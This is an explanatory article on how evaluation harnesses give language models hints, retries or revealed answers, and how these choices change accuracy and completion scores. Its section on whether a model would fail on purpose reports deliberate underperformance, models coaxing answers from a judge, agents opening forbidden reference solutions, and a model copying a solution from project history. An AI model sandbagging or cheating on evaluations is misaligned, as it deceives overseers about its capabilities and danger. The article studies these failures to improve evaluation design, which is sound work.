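# Revealing answers and other harness interventions in interactive evaluations of language models

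## What is a harness intervention in an interactive evaluation?

To evaluate a language model, an evaluator gives it an input and grades the output. Many evaluations are lists of separate questions. The model answers each one without seeing the others, so a wrong answer only loses the point for that question. In an interactive evaluation, the model acts on an environment (such as a computer system, a simulated room or a game), sees how it responds, and acts again. The effects of earlier actions persist, so one mistake can spoil work that comes much later. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, warns in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that mistakes in such tests "can propagate and compound".

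The harness is the program that runs the test. It presents tasks to the model, passes the model's actions to the environment, grades them, and determines when the run ends. A harness intervention is anything the harness does during a run, beyond the task's normal responses, that changes what the model knows or where it is in the task. For example, after the model makes a mistake, the harness can allow another try, give a hint, or supply the correct answer so that the model can still attempt the rest of the task.

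Evaluation designers also choose how much each task depends on earlier work. *No Reset* (2026) runs the same tasks each in a fresh session and then one after another in a single long session. In the long session, each task from GAIA2, a benchmark for AI assistants in a simulated environment, starts from the state the previous task left, including any errors. For SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the conversation carries over, but the harness resets the code to each task's official starting point, so a bad edit in one task doesn't affect the code for the next.

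"Harness" can also mean an agent harness, the layer of tools, context management and controls that lets a bare model carry out a job. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word from the tack of a draught horse to software testing, then to the evaluation harness and, recently, the agent harness. Macedo separates the last two by timing: an evaluation harness measures from outside after the work is over, and an agent harness acts during the work. Interventions don't fit this distinction well, because the evaluator's own program makes them in the middle of a run. The source of the help is a more useful test. In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), where agents play video games, a supervisor component allows three failed attempts at each intermediate subgoal before moving on, and can write a hint between attempts. These hints look just like interventions, but they come from the agent's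 side, since the supervisor is part of the agent under test and only the environment's own check decides success.

### The harness loop

In an invented puzzle, a simulated room holds five boxes, each with a number lock. The card on box 1 has the clue to its code, and each of the first four boxes contains the clue card for the next. The first code is the number of days in a leap year, 366. The second is the sum of the first code's prime factors (2 + 3 + 61 = 66). The third is the second multiplied by six (396), the fourth is the third written backwards (693), and the fifth is the fourth divided by seven (99). Each box is a step, meaning one separately graded part of a longer task. The harness allows three graded tries at each step, so the attempt limit, K, is 3.

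The loop starts when the harness presents a step. For box 2, the harness shows the model the card, the state of the boxes and the record of the run so far, including 366.

Next the harness receives an attempt, which here is a code that the model enters in the lock. Only attempts go to the grader. Anything else the model does first, such as rereading the card or factorising 366 on a scratchpad, is an action. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), separates the two by having the model call a special submit tool when it has an answer, according to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documentation. The two are still easy to confuse. The changelog of Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a test of hacking skill, records a May 2026 fix to code that had used the limit on a model's turns as its limit on submissions.

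The next step is grading. A number lock always grades 61 correctly, but other graders make mistakes. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a task of *n* steps with up to *k* attempts at each, where an evaluator judges every attempt correctly with probability α. When α is below 1, the evaluator rejects some good attempts, which uses up tries unnecessarily. It also accepts some bad attempts, so the run continues past a failed step without retrying it.

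*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of reply that a harness can give after a failed attempt is graded: a bare verdict of right or wrong, the grader's raw output (such as the details of failed tests), and a critique written by a language model. If the model submits 61 and the harness replies "wrong code", the model can rule out only 61. Raw output can give away much more, because test diagnostics sometimes include the expected result. A log line reading "expected 66, got 61" is an answer reveal, even if the designers of the harness didn't intend it as one.

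Whether telling the model only that its answer is right or wrong counts as an intervention depends on the task. If the model is trying to open a lock in a puzzle, the message "wrong code" is not an intervention, because the lock staying shut would tell it the same thing. Candidates in a written exam normally get no marks until they have finished, so a verdict during the exam is extra information and therefore an intervention.

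Finally, the harness applies a stopping rule, which sets when a step or a whole run ends and what happens next. Inspect's standard agent allows one attempt by default. The evaluator can raise that number, rewrite the message that follows a wrong answer, or supply a function that ends the loop early. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), by contrast, if the model stops to write a message before it has solved the puzzle, the harness sends back "Not done yet, keep going!!", and the run continues until the model solves the puzzle, gives up or reaches 5,000 moves.

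The fact that a run has ended is weak evidence that the agent succeeded. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), an interactive episode can end because the agent stops, the environment reaches a terminal condition, the budget runs out or the software fails. The evaluator then checks the result, regardless of what the agent declared. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Fail* that a run can also end abnormally and still earn credit.

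### After the third wrong code

Suppose the model opens box 1 and gets stuck at box 2. It enters 61, the largest prime factor, then 63, which leaves out the 3, and then 64, which leaves out the 2. The harness returns "Wrong code" each time, and the third failure reaches the limit. The transcript (the full record of the run) is the same under every rule up to this point, but the next entry depends on the rule.

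| Rule | Next entry in the transcript | What the model has now |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | "No tries left. The run is over." | Nothing more; boxes 3 to 5 never come up |
| Skip the step | "No tries left. Card for box 3: multiply the last code by six." | The next card, without the number it refers to |
| Give a hint | "Add every prime factor, including the smallest. One more try." | A better method; it must still find the code |
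| Reveal the answer in text | "The code for box 2 is 66." | The code; the box stays shut until the model enters it |
| Change the state | "Box 2 is now open." The dials stand at 66. | An open box, the next card, and the code if it looks at the dials |

Ending the run is the strictest of these interventions. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for its main score. In this benchmark, a coding agent must keep one program working through 5 to 15 rounds of changing requirements. The run stops the first time the program fails a round's tests, and every later round scores zero.

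Skipping a step can affect later answers, depending on how the steps connect. A model that carries 64 forward will get 384 for box 3, 483 for box 4 and 69 for box 5, so every code is wrong even though it follows every card correctly. Skipping can also reveal the missed answer if the next question contains it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) breaks hacking tasks into ordered questions, accepts one answer to each, and moves on to the next whether or not the answer was right. In one example, the second question is which file contains a certain vulnerability, and the third is about the vulnerable operator in google2fa.php. That file is the answer to the second question, so a model that missed it learns it anyway.

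A hint is information that helps with a step without completing it, and it can help on the current step only if the rule also allows another try. Hints vary widely in strength. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a weak one in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They test base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and sometimes repeat one action endlessly. The harness prompts such a model once to try a different approach, and ends the run if the repetition returns.

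*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarts agents just after an error, usually one that another model made, and varies how much the harness tells them: nothing, that an earlier action was an error, which action it was, or what the action changed and how to repair it. For box 2, the most detailed hint might be "you left out the factor 2; add it to 64", which is very close to a reveal.

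Many harnesses intervene after a period without progress instead of after wrong answers, which suits games that have nothing like a submitted answer. *VisEscape* (2025), a set of virtual escape rooms, has a setting in which the model gets a guideline message for the next checkpoint after being stuck for 30 moves. *FlashAdventure* (2025) takes its hints from complete walkthroughs of adventure games and, in one game, gives them after 100 moves without a milestone. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024), another collection of escape games, provides help after 50 consecutive actions without progress so that every game reaches its end, and counts this help as "hints". Help that guarantees completion must eventually amount to the answer, so when interpreting a score, it should be treated as closer to revealing the answer.

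An answer reveal gives the model the correct answer to a step, usually after K failures. Changing the state is a different operation. Shen and colleagues do this for a second score, by having the harness apply the reference solution to all the rounds before the one they want to test. Their state change also reveals answers, because the agent can open those files and read how the reference solution works. Other state changes don't. If the harness opened box 2 and reset the dials to zero, the model would have the card for box 3 but not the number to multiply. An answer reveal can also leave the state unchanged, since a robot that is told exactly where the cup is still has to pick it up. Dokme and colleagues require the agent to make the repair in all four of their conditions, and they label and report separately a control in which the harness makes it.

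### Distinctions that matter for scores

A harness can give help only to models that fail, or give it to every model. Under the reveal rule, a model that fails box 2 three times is told that the code is 66, and a model that solves the box is told nothing. Both then start box 3 with the right number, but the first has three wrong codes and a correction in its record, while the second has its own successful working. The harness could instead announce 66 to every model before box 3, whether or not it had found the code. This is oracle carryover. (With self-carryover, each model works from its own earlier answers, right or wrong.) The second score of Shen and colleagues uses oracle carryover, since every agent starts the target round from the reference state. Hints can also be given regardless of failure. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares runs that show the puzzle-setters' hints to every model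 with runs that show them to none. Qin and colleagues combine both kinds of help. They start every model from the same short stretch of another model's work, but give one-line hints only to models that struggle.

Help also differs in which step it affects. The hint about the smallest factor improves the model's chances at box 2. A reveal after the last graded try at box 2 cannot change that box's result, so it affects boxes 3 to 5 instead. The model can also work out from 66 that it dropped a factor, which would help if box 4 asked for prime factors again.

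Revealing an answer does not settle whether the step counts as solved. The model reads "66", enters it, and the lid of box 2 opens. A grader that checks only the lid records a success, while a grader that closed the step after three tries records a failure from the same transcript. Cybench has two scores that can differ in a similar way. One is the share of questions the model answered correctly, so a miss on the second question still counts against it. The other depends only on the final question, which asks for the secret string that is the goal of the whole task, so a run with an early miss can count as a complete success.

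## Why give a model the answer, and why not?

If three wrong codes at box 2 end the run, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the model can multiply by six. Revealing the correct code, 66, lets the run continue, but the model can no longer be credited with opening all five boxes by itself. Whether to reveal the code depends on what the score is for. Evaluators use scores to find a model's weak points (diagnosis), to order models from best to worst (ranking), to forecast how a model will do in real use, and to judge whether it could do something dangerous. An argument that is decisive for one of these purposes can be irrelevant to another.

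### The case for a reveal

The main argument is that one early failure hides every later skill. It assumes that the steps call for different skills and that the model can't attempt a later step without the earlier answer. Both hold for the boxes, where a model might be bad at prime factors and good at division. *ChemArgus* (2026), a benchmark of chemistry problems, applies the same idea, though with oracle carryover and not with a reveal after failure. It asks the same subquestions in three ways: all at once, in order with the model's own earlier answers in view, and in isolation with the correct result of the preceding subquestion. If a model does much better in isolation than in order, the errors it inherited from its own earlier answers are a likely cause. (The shorter context could also help, since the in-order setting keeps everything in one session.)

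Evaluators can sometimes test a step with a separate question instead of intervening in the run. In box 3, they could find out whether the model can multiply by six by asking it separately to multiply 66 by six. This works less well when a step starts from a half-finished program or a partly searched computer network, because the evaluator would have to rebuild that state for every step.

*STaD* (2026) offers a compromise for questions that need several steps of reasoning. The model first tries every question unaided. The harness then presents new versions of only the questions the model got wrong, each revealing more of the intermediate steps. This preserves the unaided score, and the first version the model answers correctly points to the step it couldn't do.

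This argument is decisive for diagnosis, since anyone who wants to improve a model needs to know about box 4 as well as box 2. It also matters greatly for assessing danger. A model that fails at the second step of a cyberattack may be very good at the other steps, and an attacker who knows the second step could supply it. A score of zero would then make the model seem less dangerous than it is.

Revealing answers can also make it fairer to rank models. Suppose that model A fails at box 2 and model B at box 4. If each run ends there, B has faced two boxes that A never saw, so their accuracy on the boxes they attempted compares different questions. With reveals, both models attempt all five boxes, but the model that fails most also gets the most help. Oracle carryover, which gives every model the same correct answers, removes most of this imbalance if the evaluator also clears earlier attempts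 from the record. Fairness is therefore a reason to prefer oracle carryover to a reveal after failure. This reason is decisive for ranking models by their skill at later steps, but irrelevant to ranking them by how many tasks they finish alone.

A run also has limited turns, time and money, and a stuck model may use them all up on one step. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) found that agents often fall into loops, repeating the same incorrect action. It took snapshots of runs in which the agent had already repeated itself, up to six times, and tested whether it would do so again. Those runs came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, which are now old models, but long stalls also occur in harder tasks. In a Sherlock Holmes game in *FlashAdventure*, a model reached only one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints, but reached all of them within 758 turns when the harness gave hints after each long stall.

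Ending the run would save even more of the budget than revealing the answer. A reveal makes sense only if the evaluator wants data from later steps, so the budget argument depends on the argument about hidden skills and is not decisive for any purpose by itself. For forecasting, the wasted turns can even be a reason not to reveal the answer, because a customer would want to know if an agent would spend 1,000 turns making no progress at their expense.

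The last argument for a reveal is that it resembles ordinary use, in which people correct an assistant and carry on. People do persist after a poor answer. Of the conversations that *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected from real users, 61.5% included at least one follow-up prompt, and failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns, compared with 3.12 for successful ones. But users seldom supply the correct answer when they follow up. A user who knows only that the code crashed can say that the answer is wrong or paste in an error message. Some users give up, including one participant who stopped because troubleshooting had become "too much work".

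The argument is stronger when an expert is available. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent for open-world tasks that learns when to consult a human expert and how to use the advice. This help considerably improves its performance. Similarly, a lawyer might correct a date in a draft and tell the assistant to continue. Runs with corrections are the right test for predicting how a model will perform in this kind of use. The evaluator should be able to say who would supply the answer and when.

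### The case against a reveal

In most deployments, nobody could give the model the answer. Someone who leaves an agent to repair a program overnight doesn't already have the repaired program, and a user who knew the code for box 2 would have little reason to ask an agent for it. A completion rate that includes runs with reveals will therefore overstate what the agent can finish in such deployments.

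Many agents can ask a person for help, but they have to notice that they need it and ask for the right thing. A harness that reveals answers automatically does both for them. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential information in software and database tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated human. The tool supplied the missing information only if a question was aimed at a real gap. With all the information supplied in advance, four models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three tries. When they had to ask for it, they completed 5% to 39%. On software tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The models were from early 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. The experiment also withheld facts that no amount of skill could recover, so it is not a test of answer reveals, but it shows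 how much an automatic reveal can do for a model. If the goal is to forecast how a model will perform in a real setting, this is a decisive argument against revealing answers, unless someone in that setting will watch each step, know the answer and speak up without being asked.

A reveal may also teach the model something that helps on later steps, as when the code 66 exposes a dropped factor. Research on students supports this. In *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) studied a geometry tutoring program whose last hint gives the student the answer to type in. They estimated how long each student spent thinking about such hints. Students who spent longer improved more from pre-test to post-test, with correlations of 0.48 in a group of 18 and 0.41 in a group of 19. The groups are small and the evidence is correlational, but an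 answer seems able to serve as a worked example.

Learning from a correction is a useful skill, and an evaluator may want to measure it. But the score for later steps then mixes that skill with the ones those steps were supposed to test, and only the models that failed receive the correction. These problems matter most when ranking models. In diagnosis, the evaluator can often avoid them by choosing later steps that need a different method, as in box 3.

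A model that is given the answer may also not understand it. *InterFeedback* (2025) tests how models that handle images and text respond to human feedback. Its most detailed feedback includes the correct answer, to see whether the model can then produce reasoning that leads to it. In one case its researchers examined, they removed the answer but kept the rest of the guidance, and the model still failed.

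If every failed step ends in a reveal, completing the task no longer shows that a model can solve it. A model that can only copy a number into a lock will open all five boxes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes the same problem in a case where no evaluator intended a reveal. Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to add a feature to OpenLibrary, a public software project. It downloaded the project's public repository, searched the history for the change that had added the feature, and copied the finished files, so its score reflected an ability to find and copy a solution.

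Reporting assisted and unassisted completion separately is a good remedy as long as readers see both numbers, but the assisted number can't substitute for the unassisted one. Research on training also suggests this. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a result that the less a success relies on a hint, the better it transfers to work without hints, and success after a full reveal relies on help as heavily as possible. So unassisted completion has to be the measure when a ranking, a forecast or an assessment of autonomous attacks depends on whether a model can finish a job alone.

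Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Suppose the key gives 65 for box 2. In a list of separate questions, a good model would lose one point. Here the harness rejects the correct answer, 66, gives the model 65 instead, and sends it on to box 3, where it multiplies by six and gets 390 instead of 396. Real keys do contain errors, including some in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems. In a run that *Glasseek* (2026) reproduces from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, an agent found a public complaint that the key's "Tobias Smollet" should be "Tobias Smollett". The missing letter wouldn't matter to most readers, but it would affect a later step that searches for the exact name.

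A strong model might notice that the revealed answer is false and continue with its own. It would then have to contradict the harness, which might mark it wrong again. To measure how well models handle false answers, evaluators could borrow a design from *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), which gives models eight-step instructions that are sound throughout, flawed throughout, or sound for four steps and flawed for the next four. The flaws are plausible mistakes of method, not arithmetic. Faulty answer keys distort rankings most among the strongest models, because those models are the most likely to be right where the key is wrong. If several of them are marked wrong on a step for giving the same answer, the evaluator should recheck the key before revealing anything.

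### Help in tests of people

Examiners and teachers have dealt with these problems for decades. In an intelligence test given to one person at a time, the examiner may help at fixed points. Western Kentucky University's *WISC-V Observation Form* is a checklist for observing examiners who give the WISC-V, an intelligence test for children. In the Similarities subtest, the observer notes whether the examiner gave corrective feedback on a sample item and on items 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9. These are teaching items. If the child answers one wrongly, the examiner explains the correct answer so that the child understands the task. In Block Design, where children copy patterns with coloured blocks, the examiner corrects a rotated pattern only the first time.

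The examiner scores a teaching item on the child's own answer and corrects it afterwards, so the correction can improve later answers but not that item's score. Items often earn zero to two points, which the examiner adds up into a raw score, as *WISC-IV and Intellectual Disability* explains for the previous edition. A discontinue rule ends the subtest once the child has failed a set number of items in a row.

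This is close to the opposite of a harness that reveals the answer to every failed step. The examiner helps at the start, to make sure the child has understood the instructions, but not when the items become too hard. Stopping loses little information because the items get steadily harder and don't depend on each other, so a child who fails several in a row would probably fail the rest. The boxes meet neither condition, since box 3 is easier than box 2 and needs box 2's code. The discontinue rule is therefore a good precedent for ending a run on a graded series of separate problems, but a poor one for ending it at the first obstacle in a chain.

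Answer-until-correct tests come closer to a reveal. The student keeps choosing options on a multiple-choice question until one is right, often by scratching the coating off a card. Every student learns the answer before moving on, which also helps when the next part of a question depends on it. Students earn partial credit, so a teacher might give full marks for a correct first choice, half for a second and none after that. In university exams, this has produced more reliable total scores than all-or-nothing marking, since a student who needs two choices usually knows more than one who needs four.

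The partial credit does not show how the student reached the answer, however. Schreurs, Trate and colleagues studied a 20-question chemistry test of this kind by analysing partial credit and interviewing students as they thought aloud. Analysing partial credit was more convenient, but they concluded that it sacrificed a great deal for that convenience. One reason for caution is that a student who has ruled out three of four options can get the answer without using any chemistry. InterFeedback found that models did much the same, guessing at random or working through the remaining options when they couldn't solve a problem.

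Many tutoring programs offer a series of increasingly specific hints, the last of which (the "bottom-out" hint) is the answer. They do this because students who never get help may stay stuck on a problem for good, as *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) notes. To avoid mistaking help for knowledge, the programs treat completion and mastery separately. A student can finish a problem with hints, but a step usually counts towards mastery only if the student's first response is correct and unaided. The program sets more practice until its model of the student indicates that the student has the skill. Scores from a system that gives help can still be informative. In *Looking for Sources of Error in Predicting Student's Knowledge*, Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger report a correlation of about 0.7 between their tutoring system's results and students' scores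 on a state test.

Some students learn to exploit the hints. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, called this "gaming the system", which means getting correct answers by systematically misusing a program's feedback and help instead of thinking about the material. A student might ask for hints in quick succession until the answer appears, or enter 1, 2, 3, 4 until a number works. The researchers watched 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 and saw 24% of them gaming at least once, although gaming took up only 3% of class time. The eight who gamed most scored 44% on the final test, compared with 78% for those never seen gaming.

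Weak students game more, so part of that gap reflects what they knew beforehand. Baker and colleagues therefore compared the eight heavy gamers with 24 pupils who had started with similarly low scores and never gamed. Those pupils reached 68%, but with so few heavy gamers the difference was only marginally significant. Later research has repeatedly linked gaming to poorer learning in the short and long term, according to *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026).

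How often students click through to the answer depends on how one counts. LearnLab's *Help abuse* cites a study of a geometry tutor in which students misused hints on 36% of their actions, or 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one. Many other students use hints too little. The researcher Ido Roll told Education Week (2011) that after an error, 25% of students asked for help and 75% tried again, however many errors they had already made. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) describes students who avoid hints even when they need them. Reaching the last hint isn't always abuse. In one experiment that Student Log-Data reviews, the first two hints a student requested on a problem had a negative average effect on later work, and the final hint had a positive one.

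Designers have tried to make gaming harder. The logic tutor in *The Impact of Looking Further Ahead* (2021) has no bottom-out hints. The tutor in *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) offers help when it predicts that a student needs it, so a student would have to take futile steps on purpose to exploit it. Its designers thought this unlikely because the rule was too complicated to guess. A rule that gives the answer after three failures is much easier to work out.

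### Would a model fail on purpose?

A model might fail on purpose if it knows that a reveal comes after three failures and it has more to gain from finishing the task than from solving this particular step. Entering three throwaway codes would then be an easier way past box 2 than factorising 366. The model might also stop working sooner, without planning to fail, because it expects help. In either case, the transcript could look just like honest failure, and the evaluator would record that the model lacks a skill it has.

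No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether language models do this when a harness has promised them the answer. But there is evidence that some models will take an answer when they can get one.

The closest case is in *Evaluation Hallucination in Multi-Round Incomplete Information Lateral-Driven Reasoning Tasks* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Models had up to 50 rounds to solve a riddle by questioning a judge, which was another language model. Some players admitted defeat and asked for the answer, and the judge gave it to them against its instructions. The player then repeated the answer, and the judge congratulated it on guessing correctly. Eight of the eleven models did this at least once, and it accounts for 36 of the study's 368 correct answers, or about 10%. GPT-4o got 55 riddles right without ever doing it. The players that asked for the answer exploited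 a leak, but nothing indicates that they had played badly on purpose beforehand. Others gave up without asking for the answer.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted clues to reference answers in tasks that called for independent work. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, and on matched tasks GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than more recent agents. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected, then found a colleague's submission, wrote that it shouldn't look at it, and opened it in its next action. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. A promised reveal might tempt even a well-behaved model, because waiting for it breaks no rule. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguished gaming, which uses a loophole, from cheating, which violates the rules.

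By contrast, *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often ignored complete solutions placed where they would come across them. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, agents saw a description of a command that returns the full solution in over 90% of attempts but used it in fewer than 7%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they found the solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. However, the models were weaker than those that Phan and colleagues tested, and more reasoning increased use of the solutions. When gpt-oss-120b found a solution on Terminal-Bench, it used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high. The solutions were also unexpected, unlike a reveal announced in the instructions, so the result offers only limited reassurance about announced reveals.

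Models can fail on purpose when a prompt gives them a reason. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming by AI systems, describes an experiment in which a model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it otherwise would have, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning. Getting deployed is a much stronger motive for failing than skipping a step.

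Such failures are hard to detect from wrong answers alone. Neuropsychologists look for people who score below chance on forced-choice questions, since someone who is wrong more often than a guesser must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer, so they did not score below chance. The method can't work on a three-digit lock, because guessing almost never succeeds and leaves no room to score lower.

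The evaluator could learn more from an experiment that gives the same tasks to two groups of runs, announces the reveal to only one, and compares first-attempt and within-K accuracy before any run has received an answer. Lower accuracy in the group that expects help would show that the promise reduces effort or encourages deliberate failure. Keeping the rule secret is only a partial remedy, because a model that receives one answer after three failures can infer what will happen at the next box. Another remedy is a scoring penalty for help. Trinh and colleagues score agents on their questions as well as their results, so an agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%. But a penalty works only if the model prioritizes its score over reaching the end.

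Until someone runs that comparison, the possibility matters most when assessing how dangerous a model is, because the most serious error there is mistaking a deliberate failure for inability. Evaluators can reveal answers to explore later steps, but they should judge the model's ability on the failed step from runs in which it has no reason to expect a reveal.

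## How does a reveal change the arithmetic of accuracy and completion?

A reveal lets the model attempt later steps, so it changes any score that averages over steps, even though the model's ability is unchanged. The five-box example illustrates the size of this change under the simplifying assumptions that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others and that how the model got one code doesn't affect its chances at the next box.

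### One model, five scores

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt opens a box, *K* the attempt limit and *n* the number of boxes. Suppose that p = 0.25, K = 3 and n = 5. The model fails a box only if all three attempts fail, so its within-K accuracy, *q*, is

q = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ = 1 − 0.75³ = 57.8%.

To finish without help, the model has to open all five boxes itself. The chance of that is qⁿ, or 0.578⁵ = 6.5%.

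If the run ends at the first failed box, the model solves box 1 with probability q, but it solves box 2 with probability q², because it has to open box 1 first. The expected share of boxes solved is

(q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵) / 5 = 25.6%,

which is about 1.3 boxes. With a reveal after every third failure, the model attempts all five boxes and solves 57.8% of them, or about 2.9. It also finishes every run, since it can open any box it failed by entering the revealed code. Assisted completion is therefore 100%, whatever the value of q.

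The table compares this model with one that is twice as likely to succeed on each attempt. First-attempt accuracy here assumes the model gets to try every box.

| Score | p = 25% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | 25% | 50% |
| Within-K accuracy | 57.8% | 87.5% |
| Share of steps solved if the run ends at the first failed step | 25.6% | 68.2% |
| Unassisted completion | 6.5% | 51.3% |
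| Assisted completion | 100% | 100% |

The figures in each column describe the same model but differ in how strongly they respond to an improvement. Doubling *p* multiplies unassisted completion by almost eight, raises within-K accuracy by half and leaves assisted completion unchanged. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives how sharply completion responds when steps are already reliable. If every step succeeds with probability q, the longest chain that the model finishes with probability s has about ln(s) / ln(q) steps. Raising q from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the chain that the model has an even chance of finishing, from about 69 steps to 138.

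Assisted completion becomes informative again if the evaluator counts the reveals. The model with p = 25% finishes 6.5% of runs with no reveals, 30.0% with at most one, and 64.4% with at most two.

### How the ranking can change

Steps usually differ in difficulty, so let q₁ be the within-K success rate at step 1, q₂ the rate at step 2, and so on. Two invented models attempt the same four steps.

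| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates at steps 1 to 4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Share of steps solved if the run ends at the first failed step | 50.6% | 25.8% |
| Share of steps solved with reveals | 60% | 75% |
| Unassisted completion | 7.3% | 21.9% |

A is far ahead if the run ends at the first failed step, but B is ahead with reveals. The reason is that the first score is

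(q₁ + q₁q₂ + q₁q₂q₃ + q₁q₂q₃q₄) / 4,

in which q₁ appears in every term and q₄ only in the last. B fails step 1 in 70% of its runs, and each of those runs also forfeits three steps that B is good at. With reveals, the score is just the average of the four rates, so each step counts once.

The probability of finishing unassisted is the product of the four rates, so the order of the steps doesn't affect it. B has one weak step and A has two, so B is three times as likely to finish unassisted. Ending the run favours A here, even though A is less likely to do the whole job and ending the run looks like the strict choice.

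If the same four steps came in the opposite order, ending the run would give A 13.6% and B 66.4%, while the other two scores would stay the same. When runs end early, the position of a weakness also affects how much fixing it raises the score. Raising B's success rate by ten percentage points at step 1 would add 8.6 points to its score, but the same improvement at step 4 would add only 0.6. With reveals, either improvement would add 2.5 points.

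Accuracy with reveals can rank models differently from unassisted completion. On a four-step task, a model that always solves the first three steps and never the fourth scores 75% with reveals but never finishes without them. A model with a 70% chance of solving each step averages 70% with reveals and finishes 24% of its runs without them.

### Which steps to count

Evaluators who end runs early sometimes divide the number of steps solved by the number reached, to avoid penalizing a model for steps it didn't reach. By this measure A still leads, 68.6% to 56.9%. A solves an average of 2.03 of the 2.95 steps it reaches, and B solves 1.03 of 1.81. Every run reaches step 1, but only 27% of B's runs reach step 3, compared with 81% of A's. Step 1, B's one weak step, therefore makes up more than half of the steps B attempts.

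There are also two ways to calculate this measure. For the five boxes, dividing the total steps solved by the total steps reached across all runs gives 57.8%. Averaging the fractions from each run gives 37.9%, because a run that fails at box 1 scores zero out of one and counts as much as a run that reaches box 5.

The runs that reach late steps are also not typical. Suppose that half of the puzzles are easy for the model, with a success rate of 90% at every box, and half are hard, with a rate of 25.6%. The average is still 57.8%. But if runs end at the first failed box, the success rate at box 5 is 89.6% among the runs that reach it. The model seems to improve during the task because almost all the hard puzzles have dropped out. With reveals, every run reaches box 5, and the measured rate there is 57.8%.

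The same effect makes it harder to infer how agents fail from how their success rate falls with task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing at each successive stretch of a task. Ord later concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves behind this conclusion can't establish it, because tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce the same curves.

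A benchmark can use more than one denominator in a single table. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), coding agents extend their own programs through a total of 196 checkpoints. Solve rates cover all 196, with missing checkpoints counted as unsolved, but cost and code quality cover only the checkpoints that ran. Kimi K2.6's total cost divided by its cost per checkpoint implies that it ran about 180. Its solve rate is 10.7% of all 196 checkpoints but would be about 11.7% of those 180, ahead of GPT 5.3 Codex at 11.2%.

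*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar games with successive levels, keeps every level in the denominator and scores uncompleted ones as zero. It also gives later levels more weight, because the early levels are easy and an agent may pass them by chance. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. Weights like these partly offset the influence of early steps. With weights of 1 to 4 on the four steps above, and runs that end at the first failure, A would score 35.4% and B 24.4%, which narrows A's lead from 25 points to 11.

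### What a revealed step earns

With reveals, the evaluator must also decide how much credit to give for a step whose answer the model received. If that credit is *c*, the expected score on the five boxes is q + c(1 − q).

| Treatment of a revealed step | Score on the five boxes |
|---|---|
| Zero credit | 57.8% |
| Half credit | 78.9% |
| Full credit | 100% |
| Left out of the calculation | 100% |

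A grader that checks only whether the lid is open can give revealed steps full credit by accident. Leaving those steps out inflates the score just as much, because the harness reveals exactly the steps that the model failed, so only successes remain. It also inflates first-attempt accuracy, which rises from 25% to 43.2%.

Half credit for every reveal would bring A to 80% and B to 87.5%, halving the gap between them. No fixed credit below 1 could reverse their order, but credit that depends on the number of tries can reverse the order of two models. Suppose a step earns full credit on the first try, half on the second and nothing on the third. A model that solves half of the steps on the first try and never solves the others gets 50%. A model with an independent 25% chance of solving a step on each try solves more steps within three tries (57.8%) but gets 34.4%.

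Zero credit is the best default because the result is then the model's own within-K accuracy. But this score still credits the model for later steps that it solved only because it had received an earlier answer. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark of long research questions, addresses a related problem in a setting without reveals. It reports both the share of correct conclusions and a score in which the credit for a conclusion depends on the conclusions that lead to it.

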